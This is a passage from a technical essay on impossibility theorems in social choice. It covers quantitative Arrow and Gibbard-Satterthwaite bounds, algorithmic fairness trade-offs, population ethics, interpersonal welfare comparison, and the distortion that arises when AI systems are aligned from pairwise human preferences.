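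*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for cycles to an ordinary reward. This raised average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.7 percentage points with one base model and 0.85 with another. The test mainly requires a model to pick the best of four answers, which an ordinary ranking can do. The gain may therefore come from the extra flexibility the term adds, and it is weak evidence that people's preferences are cyclic.

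Anyone who does count cycles must separate them from noise. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measures inconsistency in a single AI judge rather than majority cycles, but it identifies a difficulty that applies to both. If a judge always prefers A to B and B to C, a simple count treats a 49% preference for A over C as just as serious a violation as 0%, although 49% is nearly a tie. Human ratings are also unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts. Reversing a single majority can create or remove a cycle.

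Ordinary reward models perform well. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight of them with only the Bradley-Terry formula, and the best averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model. These scores are only limited evidence that cycles rarely matter, because the team in effect restricted the domain by choosing the data. Human annotators followed a written guideline for each example, and an earlier reward model helped decide which of the remaining labels needed checking. Both steps probably removed some of the disagreements that could form cycles. The team acknowledges that its protocol may not fully capture minority preferences.

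### Benchmarks with measures as voters

Benchmark results are easier to check, because every measure ranks every model. In the study by Gordienko and colleagues described earlier, majority voting among measures usually gave a transitive ranking. The researchers also tested whether the measures' rankings were single-peaked, which guarantees a transitive result. They combined 83 sets of language models with 42 sets of measures, and in 40.9% of the 3,486 resulting settings, the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects.

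Measures can produce single-peaked rankings even when they disagree on the winner. On questions about human aging, a newer version of GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. If the models are placed on a line with the older GPT-4 in the middle, all three rankings are single-peaked. The older GPT-4 also wins by majority, because it beats each of the other models on two of the three measures.

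The structure weakens when measures of efficiency (speed and length) join measures of accuracy:

| Three measures used | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Transitive majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The high figures are less reassuring than they look. The accuracy measures differ only in how much extra text or variation in formatting they allow, so two of them usually agree and form a majority whatever the efficiency result. The ranking is then transitive because accuracy almost entirely determines it. A benchmark designer could pass the test just by adding near-copies of a favorite measure.

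How often rankings are single-peaked also depends on the number of models. With three models and three measures, random rankings are single-peaked 77.8% of the time, compared with 92.6% for the real rankings. With five models the figures are 11.0% and 58.8%, which is much stronger evidence of structure in the real rankings. With nine models, the figure for real rankings falls to 22.6%.

Gordienko and colleagues found less structure in OpenML, a collection of results for older machine-learning methods. They ranked seven methods on each of 80 datasets by accuracy, training time and prediction time. The rankings were single-peaked on none of the datasets and group-separable on four. Yet majority voting gave a transitive ranking on 40 datasets, and on 61 one method beat every other by majority. Testing only for single-peakedness would therefore have missed every dataset on which majority voting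 worked.

The researchers therefore suggest checking the majority ranking directly when the structural tests fail. If it contains a cycle, a designer can look for a model that beats every other model or, if there is none, report a shortlist, which is the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it. This is sensible advice once the results are in, but it is less useful to someone who has to fix a rule in advance, because the next model to enter can create a cycle.

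### Equal base rates and perfect prediction

The two exceptions to the fairness theorem, equal base rates and perfect prediction, are domain restrictions too. Both are much narrower than single-peakedness, and a court cannot choose its defendants to make base rates equal. Near-perfect prediction is more realistic for an outcome that is already settled, such as whether a patient has a broken bone, than for a future one, such as whether a defendant will be arrested in the next year.

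A court could try to create equal base rates by comparing only similar people. Suppose that in both of two groups, 60% of people with many prior arrests reoffend and 20% of people with few do. If everyone with many arrests gets a score of 0.6 and everyone else gets 0.2, the score meets all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions among people with similar records. But suppose 750 of every 1,000 people in group 1 have many arrests, compared with 250 in group 2, and the court flags everyone who scores 0.6:

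| Out of 1,000 people | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffend | 450 | 150 |
| Flagged, do not reoffend | 300 | 100 |
| Not flagged, reoffend | 50 | 150 |
| Not flagged, do not reoffend | 200 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 60% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 50% |

The conflict returns when someone compares the whole groups. Whether the narrower comparison is right depends on what the arrest records mean. If police arrest people in group 1 more often for the same conduct, comparing only people with similar records hides that unfairness.

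### Do rival population views agree on real choices?

The philosopher John Broome has worried that governments cannot settle climate policy until population ethics is settled, because the policy will affect how many people exist. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2021) gives two reasons to worry less.

Rival theories may recommend the same policy. A realistic example is spending on the education and status of young women in poorer countries. Suppose this improves lives now, speeds up economic development and slows climate change. Suppose also that some women choose to have fewer children, but the safer climate later allows more good lives than those choices prevent. Total utilitarianism, average utilitarianism and views that give priority to the worst off can then all support the spending.

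Total and average utilitarianism agree about a policy that replaces 10 billion people at welfare level 50 with 9 billion at level 60, because both total and average welfare rise. This example stipulates the policy's effects, so it shows only that agreement is possible. If the policy left only 7 billion people at level 60, total welfare would fall and the two theories would disagree. Arrhenius and colleagues point out that animals may be a real case of disagreement, since changing conditions may affect the number of animals much more than the welfare of each one. Theories that agree on the best policy can also disagree about how much worse the second-best is, and a politician who has to trade some climate action for better health care needs to know the size of that difference.

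They also argue that the conditions need to hold only for populations that could matter in practice. They suggest generous limits, such as 10^58, an estimate of how many simulated human lives the energy in the universe could support. A theory could match total utilitarianism up to the limit, with the value of extra people leveling off beyond it. Arrhenius and colleagues prove that such a theory meets limited versions of the conditions in Arrhenius's 2000 theorem and still avoids the original Repugnant Conclusion.

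In an appendix, they argue that anyone who wants value to vary smoothly with population size must extend total utilitarianism to every size, which would bring back the Repugnant Conclusion. This is a mistake, because a curve can be straight up to some point and then bend without any break in its slope, in the rate at which its slope changes, or in any further rate of change.

As they acknowledge, a more serious problem is that the theory keeps most of what people found repugnant. If an excellent life is worth 100 drab ones, then for any excellent population of up to 10 to the power 56 people, the theory still ranks some drab population within the limit as better. Generous limits also allow other contradictions. For example, the chain of populations used earlier to illustrate Arrhenius's sixth theorem needed only about 10 to the power 34 people.

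A tighter limit would exclude that chain, but it would not make total utilitarianism much easier to accept. Even if no population could exceed a trillion, the theory would rank a trillion people at level 3 above 20 billion people at level 100.

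## How large the conflict is: approximate and quantitative versions

One could accept every input, rather than exclude those that cause a conflict, and hope that a rule fails rarely or only slightly. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out. It guarantees only that a rule fails in at least one profile, and 100 voters who rank three options without ties can produce about 10 to the power 78 profiles. Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, points out that if paradoxes were that rare, one could argue that the theorem does not matter in practice.

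### How often majority voting produces a cycle

Three voters who rank A, B and C independently and at random produce a majority cycle 5.6% of the time, as we saw earlier. With very many such voters, the figure is about 8.8%. Mossel (2021), in *Probabilistic View of Voting, Paradoxes, and Manipulation*, derives it with a formula from Kalai. In outline:

1. Ask each voter three questions: is A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A? A consistent voter cannot give the same answer to all three, so exactly one pair of answers matches. By symmetry, the answers to any two given questions match for a third of voters.
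2. With many voters, the three majority margins therefore behave like normal random variables with correlation -1/3. Two such variables have the same sign with probability 1 - arccos(-1/3)/π, or about 39.2%.
3. The group's answers either all match, which is a cycle, or exactly one pair matches. If c is the chance of a cycle, the average number of matching pairs is 3c + (1 - c) = 1 + 2c. It is also 3 × 0.392 = 1.176, so c is about 0.088.

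Majority cycles become more likely as options are added. With very many options, the chance that one of them beats all the others by majority vote is roughly 1 divided by their number, and the chance of a complete majority ranking without cycles falls much faster.

### Rules that almost never produce a cycle

To ask whether another rule could do much better, we need a measure of how close two rules are. The distance between them is the share of profiles on which they give different results. Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and arrow's theorem*, studied rules for three options that satisfy IIA. One of the theorems covers balanced rules, which put each option of a pair on top in half of all profiles. If such a rule produces a cycle with probability less than ε, it is within Kε of a dictatorship, where K is a constant that does not depend on the number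 of voters. (Here and below, dictatorships include inverse ones.)

The count in step 3 explains why. Under a balanced rule, the group's answers to any two questions match at least a third of the time, and only a dictatorship gives exactly a third for every pair. Avoiding cycles altogether requires an average of exactly one matching pair, so each of the three pairs must match exactly a third of the time.

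For example, with 11 voters, a rule could follow voter 1 on each pair of alternatives unless the other ten all disagree. This rule has no dictator and satisfies unanimity and IIA. It produces a cycle in just under 0.1% of profiles, but it differs from a dictatorship in only about 0.3% of them.

Unbalanced rules can also avoid cycles by always ranking one option first and letting the majority order the other two. With three options, a rule that satisfies IIA and never produces a cycle either has a dictator or always ranks the same option first or last. Mossel proved in 2009, for balanced and unbalanced rules alike, that any rule that satisfies IIA and rarely produces a cycle must be close to one of these rules.

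The first version of the bound was extremely weak. It guaranteed only that a rule at distance ε from every degenerate rule produces a cycle with probability at least exp(-C/ε²¹), for some constant C. If ε is 10% and C is 1, this bound has more than 400 quintillion zeros after the decimal point. Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, improved the bound to Cε³ for three options and showed that this is nearly the best possible. For example, a rule could always put A above B, and put B above C, or C above A, only when an overwhelming majority wants it. If each overwhelming majority occurs in 1% of profiles, the rule is 1% away from the nearest degenerate one, but the chance of a cycle is only around one in a million. A cycle requires both majorities at once, and they seldom coincide because voters who prefer B to C are less likely than others to prefer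 C to A.

Keller's constant is also extremely small, so the bound is not very informative about any particular election. A more useful result covers balanced rules under which no voter has much influence. As the number of voters grows, none of these rules can produce cycles noticeably less often than majority voting, so the 8.8% chance of a cycle under majority voting is close to the minimum for these rules. Condorcet's paradox is therefore a weaker objection to majority voting than it first seems.

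Many rules, including the Borda count, always return an ordering but violate IIA. Mossel describes a test for them suggested by the computer scientist Noam Nisan. The test starts with a random profile and two options, then redraws everyone's ranking at random while keeping each voter's order of those two. IIA requires the collective order of the pair to stay the same. If it rarely changes, whichever pair is chosen, the rule must again be close to a degenerate one. This can be shown using a second rule, which orders each pair the way the original rule most often does given each voter's order of that pair. The second rule satisfies IIA and differs little from the first, so it rarely produces a cycle, and the earlier theorem applies. The Borda count is far from passing this test. With three options and many random voters, its order of the pair reverses in about 15% of redraws (arccos(8/9)/π,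 by a normal approximation).

Similar results hold for group decisions that do not involve rankings. Suppose three judges decide whether there was a contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable, which requires both. One judge says yes to all three, one accepts only that there was a contract, and one accepts only that the defendant broke whatever agreement there was. Majorities then find a contract and a breach but no liability. *Classification aggregation* (2026) recounts that the only rules that respect unanimity and never produce this inconsistency are oligarchies, which answer yes when every member of a fixed group does. *Approximate polymorphisms of predicates* (2025) proves, for any logical constraint of this kind, that rules that are nearly always consistent are close to rules that always are.

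### How often can a voter manipulate the result?

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem also guarantees only one bad profile. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) showed in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* that there must be many. They considered rules for n voters and three options that are at least ε away from any dictatorship and from any rule with only two possible winners. If a random voter in a random profile switches to another random ranking, that voter gains with probability at least Cε⁶/n, or C′ε²/n if the rule treats all options alike. The proof quantifies the earlier argument from manipulation to IIA. If manipulation rarely works, the choice between two options hardly depends on the third, and one can build a rule that satisfies IIA and rarely produces a cycle.

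Two later theorems cover more options:

- Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved that with k options, where k is at least four, a voter can manipulate the result in at least ε²/(10⁴n³k³⁰) of profiles. The rule must treat all options alike and be at least ε away from any dictatorship.
- Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the requirement to treat options alike and covered three or more options. Their bound is ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷k¹⁶⁶), where ε is the distance from the nearest rule that nobody can manipulate.

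Both bounds are inverse-polynomial, so they shrink like a power of n instead of exponentially. This matters only in large electorates. With 100 voters, three options and an ε of 10%, the second bound is about 10⁻²⁶⁷, far smaller than the one profile in 10⁷⁸ that the original theorem already guarantees. The second bound becomes the larger of the two at about 400 voters. Mossel and Rácz did not try to find the best constants, and they say their bound is not tight.

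The theorems weaken one proposed defense against strategic voting, choosing a rule that makes a useful lie too hard to compute. Isaksson and colleagues showed that randomly reordering four neighboring options on a random voter's ballot succeeds often enough for a computer to find manipulations by trial and error. Friedgut and colleagues note that only a few voters may have an opportunity to manipulate.

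The true share of manipulable profiles can still be small. If the candidate with the most first places wins, one voter can change the result only when the top two candidates are tied or one vote apart. With n voters, the share of random profiles where this happens is proportional to 1/√n, so it is about a tenth as common with a hundred times as many voters. Coalitions can change the result more often. Among a million voters, the leading candidate's margin is typically around a thousand votes, and a coalition several times that size usually includes some members who would gain by switching their votes together.

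### Why random voters are a strong assumption

The percentages above apply when every ranking is equally likely and voters choose independently. Real voters share news sources, parties and interests, so their rankings tend to be correlated. Friedgut and colleagues point out that no theorem of this kind can hold for every distribution of votes, because for any rule there could be an electorate that only produces profiles nobody can manipulate.

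Mossel reports a version of the quantitative Arrow theorem in which rankings need not be equally likely, as long as each has some chance and voters remain independent. But the theorem's conclusion can then be harmless. Suppose each voter has a 10% chance of holding the ranking A, B, C and otherwise picks a ranking at random. On average, 55% of voters prefer A to B, and the same share prefer B to C and A to C. With 1,001 voters, each of these majorities appears more than 99.9% of the time. Majority voting is then very close to a rule that always returns A, B, C, which the theorem counts as degenerate. Majority voting returns the same ranking only because the voters lean that way, so this is not a flaw in the rule.

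Close contests are common when random voters are evenly divided, and in a close contest a few votes can create a cycle or change the result in favor of voters who misreport their preferences. The 8.8% figure is therefore a poor forecast for an electorate with clear majorities. It is not an upper limit either, because an electorate divided equally into Condorcet's three camps always produces a cycle.

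### Diverse benchmarks and stable rankings

Benchmark results let researchers measure a similar conflict without assuming random voters. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat tasks as voters and AI models as candidates. They score diversity from 0 (all tasks rank the models identically) to 1 (the rankings are as varied as random ones). They also estimate how much the final ranking can shift in response to changes that should be irrelevant.

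For benchmarks that combine rankings, the irrelevant change is to add weaker models. For those that average scores, one such change is to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models but keeps their order. In the example below, half the answers to task 1, a set of yes-or-no questions, become random:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average | Task 1 with noise | New average |
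|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 60% | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Model Y | 70% | 76% | 73% | 60% | 68% |

Y overtakes X, although X still wins task 1 and Y still wins task 2.

Zhang and Hardt tested seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to irrelevant changes, and none achieved a better tradeoff between diversity and stability than the straight line between a benchmark of identical tasks and one of random rankings. Similarly, Gordienko and colleagues found that majority rankings of models were most consistent when the measures were nearly identical.

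The tradeoff has been observed in existing benchmarks but not proved for all possible ones. Sensitivity measures the largest change the researchers could produce, so it may overstate the effect of adding a few new models to a leaderboard. The noise in the example may also be relevant, because it halves the gap between the models on task 1 and so halves that task's influence on the average. Whether this should matter depends on whether a gap of 20 points means the same on both tasks.

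### Nearly fair scores

The size of a fairness conflict depends on how far apart the base rates are. Under Chouldechova's identity, a tool with a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups has these false positive rates:

| Base rates | False positive rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 28% | 8.6% and 7.8% | 0.8 points |
| 30% and 25% | 8.6% and 6.7% | 1.9 points |
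| 30% and 20% | 8.6% and 5.0% | 3.6 points |
| 30% and 10% | 8.6% and 2.2% | 6.3 points |

A gap of 0.8 percentage points may be smaller than the uncertainty in the data. But if a tool covers 100,000 people in the first group who do not have the outcome, it falsely flags about 800 more of them than it would at the second group's rate.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. As the permitted error ε shrinks to zero, so does the permitted distance from one of these two exceptions. If the score is exactly calibrated, the averages used in the earlier proof give a simple version. Let d be the difference, within one group, between the average score of people with the outcome and that of people without it. If both balance conditions hold to within ε, then

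(difference in base rates) × (1 - d) ≤ ε

With base rates of 50% and 20% and an ε of 0.05, d must be at least 0.83, close to the value of 1 for perfect prediction. With base rates of 30% and 28%, the left side of the inequality is at most 0.02, so the same tolerance does not limit the score.

Smola and Smola derive a similar limit for a different pair of criteria, equal selection rates and equal error rates. For yes-or-no decisions, define the signal as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Add the gap in selection rates to the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and call the sum the total unfairness. Then

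signal ≤ (total unfairness) / (difference in base rates)

The earlier tool that flagged 80% of people with the outcome and 20% of people without it lies exactly on this limit. Its signal is 0.6, and with base rates of 50% and 20% it flags 50% of one group and 32% of the other, a gap of 18 points. To halve the gap, the designer could leave a random half of the people unflagged, regardless of their data. The tool would then flag 25% of the first group and 16% of the second. Error rates would still be equal across the groups, but the signal would fall to 0.3.

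In the Broward County data, COMPAS was far from the limit. Its signal was 0.27 for Black defendants and 0.29 for white defendants, and the base rates differed by 12 points, so the formula requires a total unfairness of about 3.5 points. The actual total was about 45 points, from a 24-point gap in selection rates and a 21-point gap in false positive rates. By these two criteria, most of the disparity was mathematically avoidable. But equalizing the error rates would have required a separate cutoff for each race and widened the gap in predictive values, which Northpointe wanted to keep equal.

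Smola and Smola also computed the best achievable tradeoff on COMPAS data and two sets of income data. Up to a point, rules with a separate, partly random cutoff for each group reached the theoretical limit. Most of the existing methods they tested for learning fair features fell well below it. Requiring exactly equal error rates did not reduce accuracy for the harder-to-predict group in any of 30 tests. The other group's decisions were less accurate than a less restricted rule could have made them. Three datasets can't show how often near-fairness is possible, but they suggest that existing tools often give up more fairness than their accuracy requires.

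### Partly satisfying the conditions of population ethics

Geoff Brennan suggested that the conditions in Arrow's theorem can be satisfied to a greater or lesser degree. *Escaping the Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* (Bykvist 2024) applies this idea to rankings of populations. If satisfaction is a matter of degree, one population axiology may come closer than another to satisfying all the conditions, even though none satisfies them completely.

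Bykvist measures how close two rankings are by Kemeny distance, which compares them pair by pair. In its usual form, a pair in opposite orders adds 2 to the distance, and a pair that is tied in only one of the rankings adds 1. In the Mere Addition Paradox, for example, we might judge that population A-plus is better than A, Z is better than A-plus, and A is better than Z.

| Ranking, best first | Distance from the three judgments |
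|---|---|
| Z, A-plus, A (total utilitarianism) | 2 |
| A, Z, A-plus (average utilitarianism) | 2 |
| A-plus, A, Z | 2 |
| Z and A-plus tied, then A | 3 |
| All three tied | 3 |

Bykvist concludes that the measure rules out every theory that is indifferent between some of these populations. The table shows how this can happen, since any ranking with a tie has a distance of at least 3. But three very different rankings share the smallest distance.

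The result also depends on how we word the judgments. In the original paradox, A-plus need only be no worse than A, so a tie is acceptable. Ranking A above A-plus is then one step from an acceptable answer, so the distance for average utilitarianism falls to 1, while total utilitarianism stays at 2. This change in wording seems too small to decide between the two theories.

Extending the measure beyond three populations is harder because there are infinitely many possible populations. We cannot simply count the pairs that a theory gets wrong, so we would have to decide how much weight each comparison deserves. Weighting comparisons by how likely anyone is to face them would favor total utilitarianism, whose most disturbing implications involve enormous populations. Weighting them by how serious a mistake would be might count against it. Bykvist also considers factors other than distance.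 Some such addition seems necessary, because someone who objects to creating terrible lives for the sake of a vast number of drab ones is unlikely to be satisfied that a theory recommends it in only a small share of cases.

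## Adding information: comparing people's welfare and tracing causes

Approximate solutions keep a rule's existing inputs and tolerate some failures. Another approach is to give the rule more information. Arrow's rules use only people's rankings of the options, so they cannot distinguish someone who would lose a home from someone who would lose a parking space. The statistical fairness criteria use only the rates of decisions and outcomes, not what causes them.

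### Which rescalings should not matter?

Arrow rejected comparisons between people's utilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would have rejected them even if we could measure how strongly each person feels, because we still couldn't say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference.

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen made the dispute more precise by asking which changes to the utility numbers preserve the information in them. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, multiplies each reading by 1.8 and adds 32, but the new readings describe the same weather. Whether today is "twice as hot" as yesterday depends on the scale, while "the temperature rose twice as much today as yesterday" is true on both scales or neither. Sen represented each assumption about measuring utility as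 a set of rescalings and required an aggregation rule to give the same ranking after any rescaling in the set.

Suppose option x gives person 1 a utility of 10 and person 2 a utility of 2, while y gives them 4 and 6. Here is what two simple rules choose before and after some rescalings:

| Rescaling | Higher total | Better for the worst-off person |
|---|---|---|
| None | x (12 to 10) | y (4 to 2) |
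| Triple person 2's numbers | y (22 to 16) | x (6 to 4) |
| Add 100 to person 2's numbers | x (112 to 110) | x (10 to 4) |
| Take the logarithm of every number | y (1.38 to 1.30) | y (0.60 to 0.30) |

Tripling person 2's numbers reverses both choices, although person 2 still prefers y to x. If nothing connects one person's scale to another's, the first two rows describe the same situation, and neither rule is acceptable. Stronger assumptions about measurement rule out some of these rescalings:

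| What we can measure | Rescalings that must not matter | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's order | Any increasing change, separately for each person | Nothing beyond Arrow's result |
| Each person's strength of preference | Multiplying and adding, separately for each person | Still nothing beyond Arrow's result |
| Who is better off than whom | Any increasing change, the same for everyone | Leximin |
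| Whose gain is larger | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same amount, adding separately | Utilitarian sums |
| Both levels and gains | Multiplying and adding, the same for everyone | Leximin, sums and some mixtures |

Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still holds for the second row. Restated for utilities, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) means that a rule can use only the utilities of x and y when it ranks them. Multiplying by a positive number and then adding a constant can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, dividing 10 and 4 by 6 and adding 1/3 gives 2 and 1. If each person's scale can change separately in this way, the rule can use only each person's order of x and y, as in Arrow's original theorem. The size of a gap has meaning only relative to another gap, and a second gap requires a third option, which IIA excludes.

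Once gains are comparable, Arrow's other conditions can hold together. In 1977 the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved that if only gains are comparable, adding up utilities is the one rule that satisfies IIA, accepts all utilities, treats everyone alike and respects a slightly stronger form of unanimity. To see why, suppose x gives two people utilities of 10 and 2, and y gives them 5 and 7.

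1. The rule treats everyone alike, so we can swap the two people's utilities under x. The comparison becomes (2, 10) against (5, 7).
2. Subtracting 2 from person 1's scale and 7 from person 2's must not matter. This leaves (0, 3) against (3, 0).
3. These differ only in who gets what, so the rule must rank them equally.

Both options had a total of 12. The same steps produce a tie whenever two totals are equal, and unanimity then ranks any option with a higher total above one with a lower total.

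Leximin instead needs welfare levels to be comparable between people. It ranks options by the welfare of the worst-off person, breaks ties by the second worst-off, and so on. D'Aspremont and Gevers showed that similar conditions, plus a requirement to ignore people the choice does not affect, leave only leximin and its opposite, which favors the best-off.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the choice of weights

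Harsanyi's 1955 theorem derives a sum of utilities from assumptions about choice under risk. It assumes that individuals and society all rank lotteries by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Suppose a fair coin decides between two outcomes. In one lottery, either person 1 gets 1 and person 2 gets 0, or the reverse. In another, both get 1 or both get 0. Each person has an even chance of 1 in both lotteries, so both people are indifferent and society must be too. If W is society's utility, then

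W(1, 0) + W(0, 1) = W(1, 1) + W(0, 0)

With W(0, 0) set to 0, the value of both people gaining is the sum of the values of each gaining alone. Someone who cares about equality could reject the assumption behind this result, because only the lottery in which both gain or neither does always leaves them equal.

The theorem also does not determine the weights. Doubling person 2's utilities and halving person 2's weight produces the same ranking. The theorem does not avoid Arrow's result by itself either, because it concerns one profile at a time. A rule that covers every profile must set the weights in each one, either by comparing people's welfare or by using information about other options, and IIA forbids the latter.

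In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparing people's satisfactions requires a value judgment that no observation can confirm. The usual ways of setting a common scale support this. One method scores everyone's best option 1 and everyone's worst option 0, so a person with a mild interest in the decision counts as much as one whose life depends on it. But Arrow described his own conditions as value judgments too, so the fact that comparing welfare requires one is hardly a reason to prefer his framework.

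A better reason to use only rankings in elections is that voters can exaggerate their utilities. If a rule adds up the utilities that voters report, person 2 in the first table can make y win by tripling the ones they report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ordinal inputs are easier to justify in a voting method than in a planner's evaluation of social policies.

Comparing people's welfare does not remove Sen's liberal paradox. Prude's right, Lewd's right and their shared preference produce the same cycle whatever numbers we attach to their feelings. At most, someone could use the numbers to decide which condition to override.

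### Populations: the theorems already assume comparisons

Comparing people's welfare does not remove the impossibility in population ethics, because Arrhenius's conditions conflict even when we can make these comparisons precisely. We need such comparisons even to state a condition such as Egalitarian Dominance.

Population ethics assumes more information about welfare than any row of Sen's scheme above. With a fixed number of people, subtracting half a point from everyone's welfare never changes which total is higher. But in the earlier example of ten people at level 8 and a hundred people at level 1, it changes the totals from 80 and 100 to 75 and 50, which reverses their order. Comparing totals for populations of different sizes therefore requires a welfare scale with a meaningful zero.

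### What a comparison hides

Developers who train on human feedback could use information about strength of preference, but a rater who picks one of two responses does not report it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much worse off this can leave users. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. The probability that a user picks one response over another is given by the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the user's utilities multiplied by a number β. A higher β makes users more likely to pick the response with the higher utility. If β is 10, a user picks the better response 73% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.1, but more than 99% of the time whether they differ by 0.5 or 1.

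Suppose β is 10 and there are many possible responses. About 32% of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 68% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. When a is compared with another response, the minority nearly always chooses a and the majority chooses the other response 73% of the time, so a wins about half its comparisons. Comparisons between any two other responses also split evenly. The data therefore look like coin flips, and no rule can find a except by luck, even though a has an average utility of 0.32 and every other response has 0.07.

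Gölz and colleagues use a population like this to prove a limit on every rule that gets one comparison per user. They measure the loss by distortion, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the rule achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited users. A distortion of 1 means no loss. The lowest distortion that any rule can guarantee is

(β/2) × (1 + e^-β) / (1 - e^-β)

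which is close to β/2 when β is large. Maximal lotteries, which choose responses partly at random, achieve it. For the Borda count, which standard reward training follows, Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion is at most the square of this number:

| β | Chance of choosing correctly when the gap is 1 | Lowest possible distortion | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
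| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

They also prove that Borda's distortion is at least about β when β is large. Developers can therefore face greater distortion when raters make fewer mistakes, because occasional reversals are the only sign that a preference is weak.

Standard training looks much worse once developers add the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues construct cases where distortion grows exponentially with β. Nearly all comparisons in these cases involve a response that the starting model hardly ever gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but is inaccurate on the responses the starting model usually gives. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. When the compared responses come from the starting model, standard training with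 a cap on rewards is within a constant factor of the best possible rule. The exponential result is therefore better read as a warning about how developers collect data than as an argument against reward models.

Actual losses may also be far below the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured welfare with ratings they had held back. A method based on maximal lotteries had an average distortion of 1.28 in the group it served worst. Their own method, which can serve different coffees to different groups, reduced this to 1.08.

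A policy that uses information about who the users are can even exceed the usual benchmark. If half of users value only response a and half value only response b, any policy that treats everyone the same has an average utility of 0.5, while giving each half the response it values raises the average to 1. But Brodkey and colleagues prove that the original limit still applies when group membership is unrelated to preferences.

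### Asking each rater more than once

A developer may also care about how evenly a response benefits people. Halpern and colleagues compare two responses. The first is worth 2 to every rater, while the second is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but an egalitarian would prefer the first.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per rater cannot reveal such differences in spread, but two can identify the whole distribution of preferences. A single comparison can also identify it if raters respond only when their preference is strong. A second answer helps because it shows which preferences occur together in the same person. For example, if half of raters prefer formal responses to casual ones and half prefer long responses to short ones, asking each rater both questions shows whether these are the same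 people.

Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Their result differs from the limit above because it rests on different assumptions. They treat utility as a weighted sum of known features, let developers choose pairs of responses that differ in any direction, and require the squares of each rater's weights to add up to 1. The last requirement amounts to assuming that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength, a comparison between people that Arrow thought meaningless.

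Gölz and colleagues also make this kind of comparison when they give every user the same β. If some people choose more carefully than others, a careful person with mild tastes will look like a careless person with strong ones. More data of the same kind could not distinguish them.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) assumes no connection between one user's utilities and another's, but keeps a common β. To rank AI models by average utility, each user must compare the same two models on the same task repeatedly. The number of repeats needed grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models, so each halving of the gap adds about the same number of repeats.

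Repeated comparisons help because a win rate is a nonlinear function of utility, and several answers from one user make it possible to correct for the nonlinearity. If a user prefers one model 90% of the time, the utility gap multiplied by β is 2.2. One of Aiyer and Shao's estimators gives an average estimate of 0.8 from one comparison, 1.7 from five and 2.0 from ten.

Few users supply that many answers. Aiyer and Shao cite a dataset of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. The theorem also requires repeated answers to be independent, but someone who sees the same pair again may remember their earlier answer. Asking users directly how strong their preferences are seems more practical. Halpern and colleagues mention the time a rater takes to answer as another possible source of this information.

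### Causal criteria for fairness

Comparing people's welfare does not change the arithmetic behind the fairness conflict. Some researchers have added information about causes instead. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) divides the resulting criteria into two families and illustrates them with college admissions.

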